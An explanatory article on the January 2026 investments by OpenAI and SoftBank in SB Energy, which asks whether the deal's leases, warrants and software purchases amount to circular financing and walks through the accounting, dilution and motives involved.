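# Circular financing in the OpenAI–SoftBank–SB Energy deal

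## What is circular financing, and who are the companies in this deal?

Circular financing is when a company funds, or receives funds from, a firm it also trades with, so that some of the money can return as sales or as a higher valuation. The phrase spread in autumn 2025, after the chipmaker Nvidia announced an investment of up to $100 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and a large buyer of Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2025) reported that the announcement added to investors' unease about an AI bubble. A smaller deal in January 2026 was similar but involved more parties. OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank each put $500 million into SB Energy, a company that SoftBank controls. SB Energy was to build a data center in Texas and lease it to OpenAI, and it agreed to become a customer for OpenAI's software.

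In a hypothetical example of circular financing, an equipment supplier pays $100 for a tenth of the shares in a young company. The company then spends $60 of that money on the supplier's equipment, which cost the supplier $30 to make.

| | Supplier | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | down 70 (−100 + 60 − 30) | up 40 (+100 − 60) |
| Revenue | 60 | none yet |
| New assets | shares bought for 100 | equipment bought for 60 |
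| Valuation | up 300, if investors pay five times sales | 1,000, since a tenth cost 100 |

The supplier has less cash than before, but its accounts show 60 of revenue and 30 of profit. The 100 it spent on shares does not reduce that profit, because accountants treat a purchase of shares as a swap of one asset for another. If an outsider later buys another tenth from the founders for 200, the supplier's own tenth is also worth 200 on paper, even though no one outside the two firms has bought anything that either firm makes.

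The outcome depends on the customer's own sales. If it uses the equipment to earn 80 a year from the public, the supplier has backed a sound business. If nobody buys, the customer closes, the supplier writes off its 100, and the profit of 30 turns into a loss of 70. The market research firm IDC (2026) calls revenue growth of this kind "real but not clean". In the example, the equipment did change hands, but the sale is weak evidence of demand because the seller supplied the money. Todd Castagno of Morgan Stanley, whom Quartz cites, warns that such loops can inflate demand and valuations without creating economic value.

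Some definitions of circular financing are broader than others. Built In, a technology site, uses the term only for suppliers that are also major investors in their customers. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) also includes arrangements that start with a loan, a lease or a purchase. The SB Energy deal mainly fits the broader definition, because OpenAI is SB Energy's tenant as well as its investor. OpenAI meets the narrower definition only because it sells software to SB Energy. Those sales are probably a minor part of their trade, because SB Energy has only 223 employees, according to Renaissance Capital's company profile *SB Energy*.

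### Three practices under one name

Writers on AI use "circular" to describe vendor financing, round-tripping, and cross-ownership between firms that do business with each other. Built In calls the industry's deals "round-trip" transactions, which blurs the distinction between a legal practice and one that can be fraud.

Vendor financing is a loan, investment or guarantee from a seller that helps a customer buy the seller's product. It is an ordinary business practice. General Motors, for example, lends people money to buy GM cars. The economics writer Noah Smith, in an October 2025 essay republished by Asia Times, sees nothing wrong with that because people want the cars. He was inclined to see Nvidia's investment in OpenAI the same way. Revenue in that deal flows only from OpenAI to Nvidia, for chips that OpenAI needs, and Nvidia has to publish its accounts because it is a listed company.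 Neither reason applies neatly to SB Energy, which both sells to OpenAI and buys from it, and which had not listed its shares when the two companies signed. Vendor financing can also be risky. Telecom equipment makers financed their customers before the crash of 2001 and took large write-downs when those customers defaulted, according to the CFA Institute.

Round-tripping is an exchange of money or goods of equal value, made mainly to report revenue and with no real business purpose. Smith imagines two startups that secretly agree to buy ads on each other's websites. Both report higher sales, but neither ends up with more cash, and investors who look only at sales overpay for the shares. The secret collusion makes this illegal. Smith adds that a milder version can arise legally when many startups happen to sell mainly to other startups.

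Two recent American cases show what prosecutors regard as fraud. In *Anil Mathews; Rahul Agarwal; Kenneth M. Harlan; and MobileFuse, LLC* (2026), the SEC, the US securities regulator, alleges that Near Intelligence, a defunct data company, and its largest customer, MobileFuse, exchanged grossly inflated invoices, which overstated Near's revenue by 27% on average. It also alleges that the defendants fabricated documents or made misstatements to deceive the auditor. In the parallel criminal case, the Department of Justice alleges that Near made inflated payments to MobileFuse, which then paid the money back. The two agencies give different totals for the false revenue, at least $37.3 million and about $25 million. The other case concerns iLearningEngines, a seller of AI education software. According to the indictment described in Carrier Management (2026), its executives sent investors' and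 lenders' money to purported customers, who returned it as revenue. Prosecutors say the company fabricated at least 90% of its $421 million of revenue for 2023.

Cross-ownership means that a firm owns part of another firm with which it trades. This is also legal, and it is becoming common in AI. "We are increasingly going to be customers of each other," Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of an alliance in which Microsoft and Nvidia fund the AI company Anthropic, which uses Microsoft's cloud and Nvidia's chips. The risk is that an owner accepts a price or a promise that it would refuse from a stranger, so companies must disclose dealings with related parties, which are firms linked to them by ownership or control. Cross-ownership can also precede round-tripping, which is more serious. According to PPC Land, Near's executives bought 10% of MobileFuse for $2 million in January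 2021, four months before the alleged round trips began.

Both prosecutions rest on sham paperwork and concealment; moving money in a circle is not a crime by itself. In *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)*, the technology critic Ed Zitron calls SB Energy a "pure, unfiltered circular financing operation". Much of his evidence comes from the prospectus that the company published in September 2026 to offer its shares to the public. Such disclosure counts against a charge of secret round-tripping, but it doesn't settle whether the shares are worth the price.

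### The companies

OpenAI needs computing capacity on a scale that few companies can build alone. Training an AI model and running it for users takes buildings full of specialised chips, which OpenAI has long rented from cloud companies. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, which in return became a key customer of Microsoft's cloud, and DW traces the later AI deals to that arrangement. Stargate is OpenAI's programme for securing more capacity in the United States. OpenAI, SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced it at the White House in January 2025, with a commitment of $500 billion and 10 gigawatts (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). Stargate covers many projects, and in September 2025 SoftBank (2025) named Milam County, Texas, as one of five new sites, with SB Energy as a partner.

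SoftBank, led by chairman and chief executive Masayoshi Son, is an investor in OpenAI and controls SB Energy, so it has an interest in both the tenant and the landlord. A SoftBank affiliate is also SB Energy's tenant at a smaller site in Austin, and another affiliate, which is not part of SB Energy, is developing the gas-fired power plant for a much larger campus in Ohio.

SB Energy started in 2019 as a developer of solar farms and batteries. In June 2026, its only operating projects were about 2.2 gigawatts of solar power and storage in California and Texas, according to Latitude Media (2026). One of its solar farms supplies a Google data center. SB Energy moved into data centers in 2025 by buying Studio 151, a firm that manages their construction and operation and had worked on 20 campuses. In the January announcement (SB Energy, 2026), SB Energy's co-chief executive Abhijeet Sathe said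 that OpenAI and SB Energy had both worked closely with Studio 151 over the previous 18 months.

SB Energy now has contracts for three campuses: Milam County, Cosmos in Austin, and PORTS-Pike in Pike County, Ohio. The prospectus, as quoted in Haaland's *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026), assigns Cosmos to SoftBank, although SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026) counts all three as OpenAI's. The discrepancy barely affects OpenAI's share, since its other two sites make up more than 99% of the contracted capacity. None of the three campuses was operating by mid-November 2026.

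Ares is an American investment manager whose infrastructure funds put $800 million into SB Energy in 2025, their third financing of the company since 2020. They bought redeemable preferred equity, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares for payment and which the company may choose or be required to buy back. Together with the $1 billion from OpenAI and SoftBank, this accounts for the $1.8 billion that Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026) reported SB Energy had raised within about a year. OpenAI's version of the January announcement (2026) mentions Ares as an investor but not as a tenant or supplier. Its investment is therefore the closest thing in the deal to an independent assessment of SB Energy, although preferred shares carry less risk than ordinary shares.

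Nvidia supplies the chips and invests in the companies that use them, including OpenAI. It had no announced role in the January deal but became involved that August, when SB Energy signed a 20-year lease with OpenAI for the Ohio campus. Under the terms in Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment there and will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. It also gave a residual value guarantee of up to $105 billion, promising to make up the shortfall if the property proves to be worth less than a set amount.

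### What the tenant rents

SB Energy leases out data centers, the buildings that house computers, but doesn't supply the computers. It finds the land, secures power and a grid connection, and constructs the building with its electrical and cooling systems. Its work extends "through the rack", the metal frame that holds the servers, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of a November filing. The tenant supplies the servers and the chips inside them, so OpenAI must pay for the use of chips as well as rent. At the Ohio campus those chips will come from Nvidia, which explains why a chipmaker would guarantee another company's building.

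SB Energy says in its prospectus that it does not expect to own or operate the gas plant for the Ohio campus, and that the SoftBank affiliate responsible for the plant has not yet financed or built it. As the landlord, SB Energy could therefore finish a building on time and still have too little electricity for it.

The Austin site can draw 70 megawatts from the grid, of which 50 reach the computers, according to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised SB Energy on bonds for the project. Cooling and other building systems use most of the rest. Developers therefore quote capacity in GW-IT, the gigawatts available to the computers. The difference between total power and GW-IT probably explains much of the gap between the two figures reported for Milam County, 1.2 gigawatts in the January announcements and 0.753 GW-IT in Quartr's summary.

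SB Energy expects about $2.5 billion in rent from Austin over 15 years, or about $167 million a year. The lease is "triple-net", which means the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Milbank described the tenant to the bond market as "high-quality". The tenant is the SoftBank affiliate, so landlord and tenant are related parties, which matters when judging how firm the $2.5 billion is.

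Developers borrow most of the cost of such buildings, and lenders want to see a tenant before they lend. The anchor tenant is the customer whose long lease makes it possible to finance the building. The developer then usually sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that holds one asset and the debt raised against it, so that a failure at one site doesn't have to bring down the others. Zitron counts 17 of these vehicles across OpenAI's leases with SB Energy.

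Signed leases also create backlog, the revenue a company expects from contracts but has not yet earned. SB Energy puts its backlog at $439 billion, compared with revenue of $138.7 million in the first half of 2026. Nearly all of the backlog is rent on unfinished data centers, and OpenAI is due to pay nearly all of that rent.

SB Energy gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares later at a fixed price, in this case one cent a share. The warrants were part of the package that secured OpenAI as anchor tenant in Milam County, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026), and were worth an estimated $3.6 billion when SB Energy issued them in January. SB Energy's accounts treat them as a discount on OpenAI's rent.

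## What did OpenAI, SoftBank and SB Energy agree in January 2026?

OpenAI and SB Energy announced their deal on January 9, 2026, in nearly identical statements on their websites. The terms included the two investments of $500 million each, the lease in Milam County, Texas, joint work by all three companies on the design of later data centers, and a promise that SB Energy would become "a major customer" of OpenAI. The announcement also mentioned $800 million that Ares, which was not a party to the deal, had invested in SB Energy. It omitted the warrants, the rent, the length of the lease and the size of SB Energy's purchases. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy* (2026) noted that the companies also did not disclose their valuation of SB Energy.

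### The investment

SB Energy said the $1 billion would support its growth as a developer of data center campuses and related energy projects. That wording doesn't tie the money to Milam County or any other site. pv magazine (2026) described the investment as funding for renewable energy, a narrower purpose than the companies announced.

SB Energy expects to spend $173 billion on 8.8 GW-IT of data centers, or about $20 billion per gigawatt, according to Quartr's summary of the November filing. At that average, the Milam County site would cost about $15 billion, fifteen times the $1 billion of new equity. SB Energy will presumably have to borrow most of the difference, and to do so it needs OpenAI's lease more than OpenAI's $500 million.

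OpenAI entered into the lease "in connection with the investment", according to Morrison Foerster (2026), the law firm that advised SoftBank. Besides shares, OpenAI secured a building and received warrants worth about seven times what it had invested. An ordinary investor receives only shares, so OpenAI's $500 million is poor evidence of what an outsider would have paid for the same stake.

Without a valuation, nobody outside the deal could tell how large that stake was. An investment of $500 million buys 10% of a company worth $5 billion but 1% of one worth $50 billion. Reuters reported in May 2026 that SB Energy was seeking a $50 billion valuation in its stock market listing, according to w.media. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* (2026) put OpenAI's expected holding after the listing at a single-digit percentage, which is too imprecise to calculate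 the price it paid in January.

The two versions of the announcement describe Ares's $800 million investment differently. SB Energy wrote that it had "previously secured" the money and dated the investment to 2025. OpenAI wrote that SB Energy had "additionally secured" the money and gave no date, so a reader could mistake Ares for a third investor in the same round. Bloomberg also dates the investment to 2025. Because Ares had decided to invest before the January deal, its investment can't confirm that the price OpenAI and SoftBank paid was fair.

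### The Milam County site

In June 2025, SB Energy was seeking a tenant for a planned $3 billion, solar-powered data center in Milam County, near the town of Rosebud and about 70 miles from Austin, according to The Real Deal's *SB Energy’s $3B data center bet wants tenants for tax breaks* (2025). The county had approved a reinvestment zone for the project, but officials refused to consider a tax abatement until SB Energy signed a tenant. OpenAI's signature therefore helped SB Energy with the county as well as with lenders.

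Construction started before the companies announced the lease. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026), which draws on satellite images and public records, dates the first land clearing to late September 2025, the month SoftBank named the county as a Stargate site. According to Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation records, the first building is a single-storey structure of 548,950 square feet with four data halls, an estimated cost of $470 million and a start date of October 20, 2025, and the tenant is not providing the funds. SB Energy was evidently confident of having a customer, or had a private understanding with OpenAI, well before January.

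The completion date on the same record is October 15, 2026. More than a month later, SB Energy reported it still had no data center in operation. The building may be late, or it may be finished but lacking power or servers. SB Energy expects its first data center revenue to come from the Austin site, according to the prospectus that Haaland quotes.

Epoch AI expects the whole Milam County site to be running by the end of 2028. Comparable projects have taken a median of two to two and a half years to go from land clearing to one gigawatt, which suggests the start of 2028, but Epoch AI added a year because delays are more likely than early finishes. It estimates the capital cost at $32.5 billion, about twice the $15 billion implied by SB Energy's average, probably because Epoch AI includes the chips. It expects the chips to match the computing power of about 2.5 million Nvidia H100s.

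Epoch AI also lists SoftBank as the owner of those chips, whereas SB Energy says its customers provide their own. Epoch AI may have assumed that the building's owner also owns the chips. If Epoch AI is right, SoftBank is paying for the chips as well as part of the landlord's equity, which leaves OpenAI with less to finance.

In January the companies also promised new generation to power the data center. SB Energy's version of the announcement names only SB Energy as planning to build it, while OpenAI's names both companies. Neither version gives the type of generation, but pv magazine reported that it would be solar with battery storage. SB Energy already has 900 megawatts of energy capacity in the county, in service since 2024, but Google has contracted for solar power from that project, according to SB Energy's *Our Approach*.

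### Why 1.2 gigawatts became 753 megawatts

The November figure for Milam County, 753 megawatts, is 37% below January's 1.2 gigawatts. Most of the gap is probably because the January figure measures total power and the November figure measures only IT power (GW-IT). SB Energy's other two campuses also have figures on both measures, from Milbank and Haaland for Austin and from Kirkland & Ellis for Ohio.

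| Site | Total power | Power for computers | Computers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 70 MW | 50 MW | 71% |
| Ohio | 10,000 MW | 8,000 MW | 80% |
| Milam County | 1,200 MW | 753 MW | 63% |

The computers' share of total power is lowest in Milam County. At Austin's ratio, 1.2 gigawatts of total power would leave 857 megawatts for the computers, which is also Epoch AI's projection for the site. At Ohio's ratio, it would leave 960 megawatts. Counting only the computers' power instead of total power therefore explains between 240 and 343 of the 447 missing megawatts. As for the rest, SB Energy may be holding some power in reserve or allowing for heavier cooling, or the companies may have scaled back the plan after January.

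SB Energy mixes the two measures on its website. One page lists "total capacity" as 10 gigawatts for Ohio, which is total power, but about 750 megawatts for Milam County, which is only the power for computers. Another page calls Milam County a "1+ GW data center". Comparing January's 1.2 gigawatts of total power with Ohio's 8 gigawatts for computers makes Milam County seem about a seventh of Ohio's size. It is less than a tenth when both sites are measured by power for computers.

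The smaller figure is also more useful for estimating the rent in Milam County, which the companies have not published. SoftBank's affiliate is due to pay about $167 million a year for 50 megawatts in Austin, or $3.3 million per megawatt. At that rate, OpenAI would owe about $2.5 billion a year in Milam County. The estimate is rough because Austin is a much smaller site and its landlord and tenant are related parties, but even half that rent would exceed OpenAI's investment within a year.

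### The design partnership

OpenAI, SoftBank and SB Energy also formed what they called a "non-exclusive preferred partnership". OpenAI contributes its own data center design, and SB Energy contributes its experience in building quickly, controlling costs and supplying power. The companies gave no price, number of sites or deadline for the partnership, and they did not explain what rights "preferred" gives them. It may mean only that each will approach the other first.

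"Non-exclusive" is clearer and means that both companies can work with others. For example, OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, is a project of Oracle and the developer Crusoe. SB Energy's website lists two more planned data centers in Texas, in Borden County and Scurry County, with about 1.7 gigawatts of combined capacity. Neither is among the three campuses for which SB Energy has contracts, so it could offer them to OpenAI's competitors. But the two companies have grown closer, and OpenAI leased the whole Ohio campus in August 2026.

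### How major a customer is SB Energy?

In January, the companies said SB Energy would use OpenAI's APIs and give ChatGPT to its employees, but they gave no figure for how much it would buy. These application programming interfaces let a customer's software send requests to OpenAI's models, and the customer pays based on usage.

SB Energy disclosed in its prospectus that it must buy at least $50 million of OpenAI software and services through 2028, TechRepublic reported. That is a tenth of what OpenAI invested. Over three years, it averages about $17 million a year, less than 1% of the estimated annual rent for Milam County. SB Energy is therefore a much smaller customer of OpenAI than OpenAI is of SB Energy.

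For a company of SB Energy's size, however, $50 million is a lot to spend on software. It had 223 employees when it filed for its listing, according to Renaissance Capital, so the minimum works out as follows:

- $50 million ÷ 223 = about $224,000 per employee
- $224,000 ÷ 3 years = about $75,000 per employee per year
- $75,000 ÷ 12 = about $6,200 per employee per month

ChatGPT accounts for the staff could hardly cost that much. Even if SB Energy had ten times as many employees, the minimum would still be more than $600 a month per employee. The yearly share of about $17 million is about 8% of SB Energy's 2025 revenue of $213.5 million.

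SB Energy must therefore be planning to buy something else, or have agreed to pay for more than it needs. The only product TechRepublic names from the filing is ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for large organisations. The most likely other product is the API, because spending on it depends on the volume of work rather than the number of staff. SB Energy designs, builds and runs data centers and sells electricity, and it could use the API to automate a lot of engineering and monitoring. But it did not describe any such project in January, and $17 million a year would be a lot to spend on a first one.

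The parties may instead have set the sum as part of the wider bargain, with little regard to how much software SB Energy would use. The commitment is a round number and exactly a tenth of OpenAI's investment, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Records of what SB Energy actually uses would help show which explanation is right. If it pays the minimum each year and leaves much of the service unused, part of OpenAI's revenue from SB Energy is effectively a discount on OpenAI's investment.

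### The companies' reasons and the payments

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, said that combining SB Energy's experience in construction and energy with OpenAI's in data center engineering gave OpenAI "a fast, reliable way to scale compute". Rich Hossfeld, SB Energy's co-chief executive, said the partnership would speed up the delivery of its campuses, and he thanked SoftBank and OpenAI for investing. The announcement included no statement from anyone at SoftBank.

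These are good reasons for a lease, but they don't explain why the tenant should also own part of the landlord. TechRepublic suggests that the arrangement aligns OpenAI's interests with those of a developer it depends on, and that OpenAI's commitment shows other investors there is demand before the buildings earn anything. Both effects are plausible. The second also helps SoftBank, because it raises the value of a company SoftBank controls.

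| Payer | Recipient | What the payer gets | Amount | Amount public in January? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SB Energy | shares | $500 million | yes |
| SoftBank | SB Energy | shares | $500 million | yes |
| OpenAI | SB Energy | use of the Milam County data center | perhaps $2.5 billion a year (estimate from Austin's rent) | no |
| SB Energy | OpenAI | software and services | at least $50 million through 2028 | no |
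| Ares (in 2025) | SB Energy | redeemable preferred equity | $800 million | yes |

The table covers only cash, so it leaves out the warrants SB Energy issued to OpenAI the same month. In January, Bloomberg described the deal as part of a "growing web of interconnected deals" that worried some observers, but investors did not learn about the warrants until SB Energy's draft prospectus became public almost eight months later.

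## What did OpenAI gain from SB Energy's warrants?

OpenAI gained warrants to buy about 3.99 million new SB Energy shares for one cent each. SB Energy's estimate of the warrants' value rose from $3.6 billion in January 2026 to $5.5 billion by June 30. OpenAI can't use any of the warrants until SB Energy lists its shares, and SB Energy was still private when it updated its filing on November 19. The gain is therefore unrealized, and its size depends on what investors will pay for SB Energy.

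### How the warrants become shares

About 1.73 million of OpenAI's warrants vest, or become exercisable, when the listing closes, and TechRepublic expects OpenAI to exercise them immediately. The remaining 2.26 million vest in portions as SB Energy's market value passes certain levels, which TechRepublic doesn't specify.

SentiSense's *SB Energy files for IPO backed by Nvidia's $3 billion investment* reports a price of $0.01 per share, so OpenAI would pay about $17,300 for the first batch and $39,900 for all the shares. A one-cent warrant is worth almost as much as the share itself if it vests, whereas an ordinary stock option usually has a price close to the current share price and pays off only if the shares rise. The chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI warrants at the same price in October 2025.

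Dividing SB Energy's estimates by the number of warrants gives a rough idea of what it thought its shares were worth.

| | January 2026 | June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All 3.99 million warrants | $3.6 billion | $5.5 billion |
| One warrant | about $900 | about $1,380 |
| The 1.73 million that vest at listing | at least $1.6 billion | at least $2.4 billion |

A warrant can't be worth more than the share it buys, so SB Energy must have valued its shares at $1,380 or more in June. Few companies list at such a high price, so SB Energy will probably split its shares first, which would raise the number of warrants and lower the value of each without changing the total. The last row gives minimum values because the warrants that vest at listing depend on one fewer condition than the others.

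If OpenAI also paid a fair price for its $500 million of shares, it received shares and warrants worth about $4.1 billion in January, roughly eight times the cash it put in.

TechRepublic's single-digit estimate of OpenAI's stake after the listing probably leaves out the warrants that vest later. At the $50 billion valuation that SB Energy reportedly wanted, the first batch of warrants would be about 5% of the company, and the shares OpenAI bought in January would add 1% to 2%. With all its warrants, OpenAI would own about 12%. These percentages assume that SB Energy used a similar valuation when it estimated the warrants' value in June.

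### Milam County or Ohio?

Press accounts disagree about which lease earned OpenAI the warrants. The Next Web's *SB Energy gave OpenAI $5.5bn in warrants to sign a 20-year lease* links them to the Ohio campus. w.media, which draws on the prospectus, links them to OpenAI's role as anchor tenant in Milam County.

The dates support w.media's account. SB Energy issued the warrants in January, when it announced the Milam County lease, and OpenAI did not sign the Ohio leases until August. The Next Web also dates the warrants to January and notes that the Texas lease came in the same period. It relied on a Wall Street Journal report published the day before SB Energy filed publicly. 李 summarised the same report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*, and wrote only that OpenAI received the warrants for becoming a data center tenant. The link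 to Ohio may therefore be The Next Web's own inference.

How generous the warrants look depends heavily on which lease is used to estimate the rent. At Austin's rate, the rent in Milam County would be about $2.5 billion a year. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) reports $430 billion of data center backlog, which allows another estimate. Subtracting the total rent due from Austin leaves an average of about $2.4 million per megawatt a year, if both of OpenAI's sites have 20-year leases.

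| Assumption for Milam County | Rent per year | Total rent | Warrants at issue, as a share of rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years at Austin's rate | $2.5 billion | $37.5 billion | 10% |
| 20 years at Austin's rate | $2.5 billion | $50 billion | 7% |
| 20 years at the backlog's average rate | $1.8 billion | $37 billion | 10% |

On all three assumptions, the warrants amount to a discount of 7% to 10%. They would be a discount of about 1% on the Ohio rent of roughly $380 billion.

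These percentages understate the discount, because OpenAI may receive many of the shares years before it pays most of the rent. At an interest rate of 8%, the warrants are worth 15% to 20% of the rent's present value, which is what the future payments are worth today.

The Ohio leases still affect what OpenAI gains because they make up most of SB Energy's backlog, which supports the market value that the later warrants depend on.

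### Why the warrants produced a loss

SB Energy recorded the warrants as a liability because it owes shares to OpenAI. It re-estimates that liability every quarter, and any increase counts as a loss.

1. In January 2026, SB Energy recorded a liability of $3.6 billion.
2. By June 30, the estimate had risen to $5.5 billion. SB Energy owed OpenAI something worth $1.9 billion more than before, so it reported a loss of that amount.
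3. When the Milam County lease starts, SB Energy will deduct the cost of the warrants from the rent it reports, spread over the length of the lease.

None of these steps takes cash out of SB Energy. The loss in the second step arose because SB Energy's shares had become more valuable, which increased the liability.

The cost in the third step is presumably the original $3.6 billion, because SB Energy has already counted the later increase as a loss. Spread over a 15-year lease, that would reduce revenue by $240 million a year. If OpenAI paid $2.5 billion a year in rent, SB Energy would report $2.26 billion of revenue but collect the full $2.5 billion in cash. These deductions have not begun, because SB Energy did not expect any data center revenue before the end of 2026.

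SB Energy reported a net loss of $3.2 billion for the first half of 2026, compared with roughly $250 million a year earlier. Revenue rose 66.4% over the same period, according to BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). The loss was about 23 times the revenue, but about $1.9 billion of it, or nearly 60%, came from OpenAI's warrants and was not money SB Energy had spent.

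### Why the loss shrank by September

SB Energy lost $1.914 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Quartr. That is about $1.3 billion less than the loss reported for the first six months, which would imply a large profit between July and September. SB Energy can't have earned that from customers, since its revenue for all nine months was $177.1 million.

Part of the explanation is that the value of the warrants can also fall, and SB Energy then reports a gain. Quartr's summary divides the nine-month loss as follows:

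| Nine months to September 30, 2026 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Revaluing warrants | $1,203 million |
| Paying staff in shares | $593.6 million |
| Everything else | $117.3 million |
| Total | $1,914 million |

By June, OpenAI's warrants alone had produced a loss of about $1.9 billion. By September, the loss from revaluing all warrants was $1.2 billion. If OpenAI holds all the warrants, their estimated value fell by about $0.7 billion over the summer, to roughly $4.8 billion.

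This explains only about half of the $1.3 billion difference. The rest may be because the sources measure the loss differently. Quartr gives the loss "attributable to equity holders", while TechRepublic gives the net loss, which normally includes the share belonging to outside investors in a company's subsidiaries. Solar farm developers often have such investors, so SB Energy's net loss could be much larger than its own shareholders' part of it.

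The two figures could also use the same measure, if SB Energy had other liabilities linked to its share price that fell in value over the summer. Either way, the smaller loss is not evidence that the business improved. The $117.3 million loss excluding the revaluation and share-based pay is a better guide to the business, though still large against revenue of $177.1 million.

### A rebate or a payment for a signature?

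SB Energy accounts for the warrants as a rebate, much like the incentives landlords often offer large tenants, such as several months without rent. It could not have afforded a rebate this large in cash, as it had only $996.7 million of unrestricted cash at the end of September. Shares cost it nothing up front, and they also align the companies' interests, as TechRepublic describes.

OpenAI was also in a strong position to ask for the warrants. SB Energy said in its prospectus that it was "substantially dependent" on OpenAI, as quoted in International Business Times' *SoftBank's SB Energy Files for IPO* (2026), and that its project financing and development plans were closely linked to whether OpenAI kept its agreements.

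The timing of the warrants weakens the rebate explanation. A tenant normally receives a rent rebate as it pays rent, but OpenAI's warrants vest when SB Energy lists and when its market value rises. None of the reported conditions require SB Energy to finish a building or OpenAI to pay for one, so OpenAI could own another $2.4 billion of shares before it has paid any rent in Milam County. AMD's warrants, by contrast, vest partly as OpenAI deploys AMD's chips.

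The Next Web describes the arrangement as "a landlord paying its anchor tenant" and notes that OpenAI benefits from the value its own signature creates. When OpenAI signs a lease, SB Energy's backlog grows, which may lead investors to value SB Energy more highly. A higher valuation makes OpenAI's warrants more valuable and can cause more of them to vest. This fits the definition of circular financing because part of what OpenAI commits in rent can return to it through the warrants.

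OpenAI would still lose money by overpaying for a building just to raise the value of its shares. If it agreed to pay rent worth $100 million more than the building justified, SB Energy's value would rise by about $100 million. OpenAI, owning 12% of the company, would get back $12 million and lose the other $88 million. Overpaying could make sense only if investors greatly overreacted to the new lease.

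The market-value milestones could change that calculation. If the later warrants vested in four equal portions, for example, each portion would be worth nearly $800 million at June's average value. If SB Energy's market value were just below a milestone, OpenAI could gain that much by signing a lease that pushed the value past it. The milestone levels therefore matter a great deal in judging whether OpenAI has a reason to sign leases it doesn't need.

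Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may also have a personal interest. International Business Times reports that he was an early investor in SB Energy, though it doesn't give the size of his holding. If he still has shares, a new lease paid for by OpenAI could make them more valuable.

The warrants' estimated value fell over the summer, in the same quarter that OpenAI signed the Ohio leases, by far its largest with SB Energy. This is some evidence that OpenAI can't raise SB Energy's valuation just by signing leases. But SB Energy may have already included those leases in its June estimate, or it may have become less confident about the listing. The Information, in *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*, reported that the company might delay the listing until 2027, which would also delay the first vesting.

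The vesting conditions make the warrants look more like a payment for signing the lease than a rebate on rent. The lease is still a genuine transaction, because OpenAI needs the computing capacity and must pay rent worth many times more than the warrants. But OpenAI might not have signed at the same rent without the warrants, so the lease is weaker evidence of what SB Energy's data centers are worth.

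### Who bears the dilution?

Dilution is the loss that existing shareholders suffer when a company issues new shares for less than they are worth. Financial News (2026) reported that OpenAI's warrants are for newly issued shares. Existing shareholders therefore keep their shares, but each one becomes a smaller part of the company, and SB Energy receives only $39,900 for the new shares.

Buyers of shares in the listing bear this cost only to a limited extent, although The Next Web argues that it falls on them. SB Energy disclosed the warrants in its prospectus, so buyers can account for OpenAI's extra shares when they decide what to pay. If they do, they will offer less for each share, and the earlier owners will bear the cost of the first batch.

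Even buyers who ignored the warrants would bear only a small part of the cost. SB Energy reportedly hopes to raise $5 billion to $7 billion. At a valuation of $50 billion, investors who put in $6 billion would own 12% of the company and bear about 12% of the dilution. These figures are only a guide, because SB Energy had not set a price or a number of shares when SoftBank Group confirmed the filing in *SB Energy Announces Public Filing of Registration Statement* (2026).

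New investors are more exposed to the warrants that vest later. Those warrants turn into shares only after SB Energy's market value reaches a milestone, so everyone who holds shares at that point gives up part of the value to OpenAI. That would include Nvidia, which has agreed to buy $1.5 billion of shares at the listing price. Ares probably has less to lose because it holds preferred shares.

As SB Energy's controlling shareholder, SoftBank probably bears the largest part of the dilution. It also owns part of OpenAI, SB Energy's tenant, so it gets back some of the value it gives up.

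## Why does SoftBank fund both the landlord and the tenant?

SoftBank's main bet is on OpenAI, and SB Energy supports that bet. OpenAI needs data centers, SB Energy can build them, and OpenAI's leases make SB Energy valuable enough to borrow against and to list on a stock exchange. By October 2026 SoftBank had paid $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI, while its known investments in SB Energy that year came to $1.5 billion. Of that, $500 million came from the January deal and $1 billion from its telecom subsidiary between April and June, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Summary of Earnings*.

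Besides those two investments, SoftBank paid $6 billion for data center and power assets in the United States between April and June 2026, according to SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026). Some of that was presumably for the Ohio power plant.

### What SoftBank owns

SoftBank will keep control of SB Energy after the listing, according to ServerNews' *Принадлежащая SoftBank компания SB Energy подала на IPO, получив поддержку NVIDIA* (2026). SoftBank has much less power over OpenAI, although it is the company's largest investor, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests $500M in SoftBank’s SB Energy unit* (2026) notes. SoftBank reportedly paid OpenAI the last $22.5 billion of an earlier funding round in late December 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own investment in SB Energy.

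In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI in three equal payments, due in April, July and October. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI was valued at $730 billion before the new money.

| | Paid so far | SoftBank's valuation of its stake | Gain on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2026 | $44.6 billion | $89.6 billion | $45 billion |
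| End of September 2026 | $54.6 billion | $99.6 billion | $45 billion |
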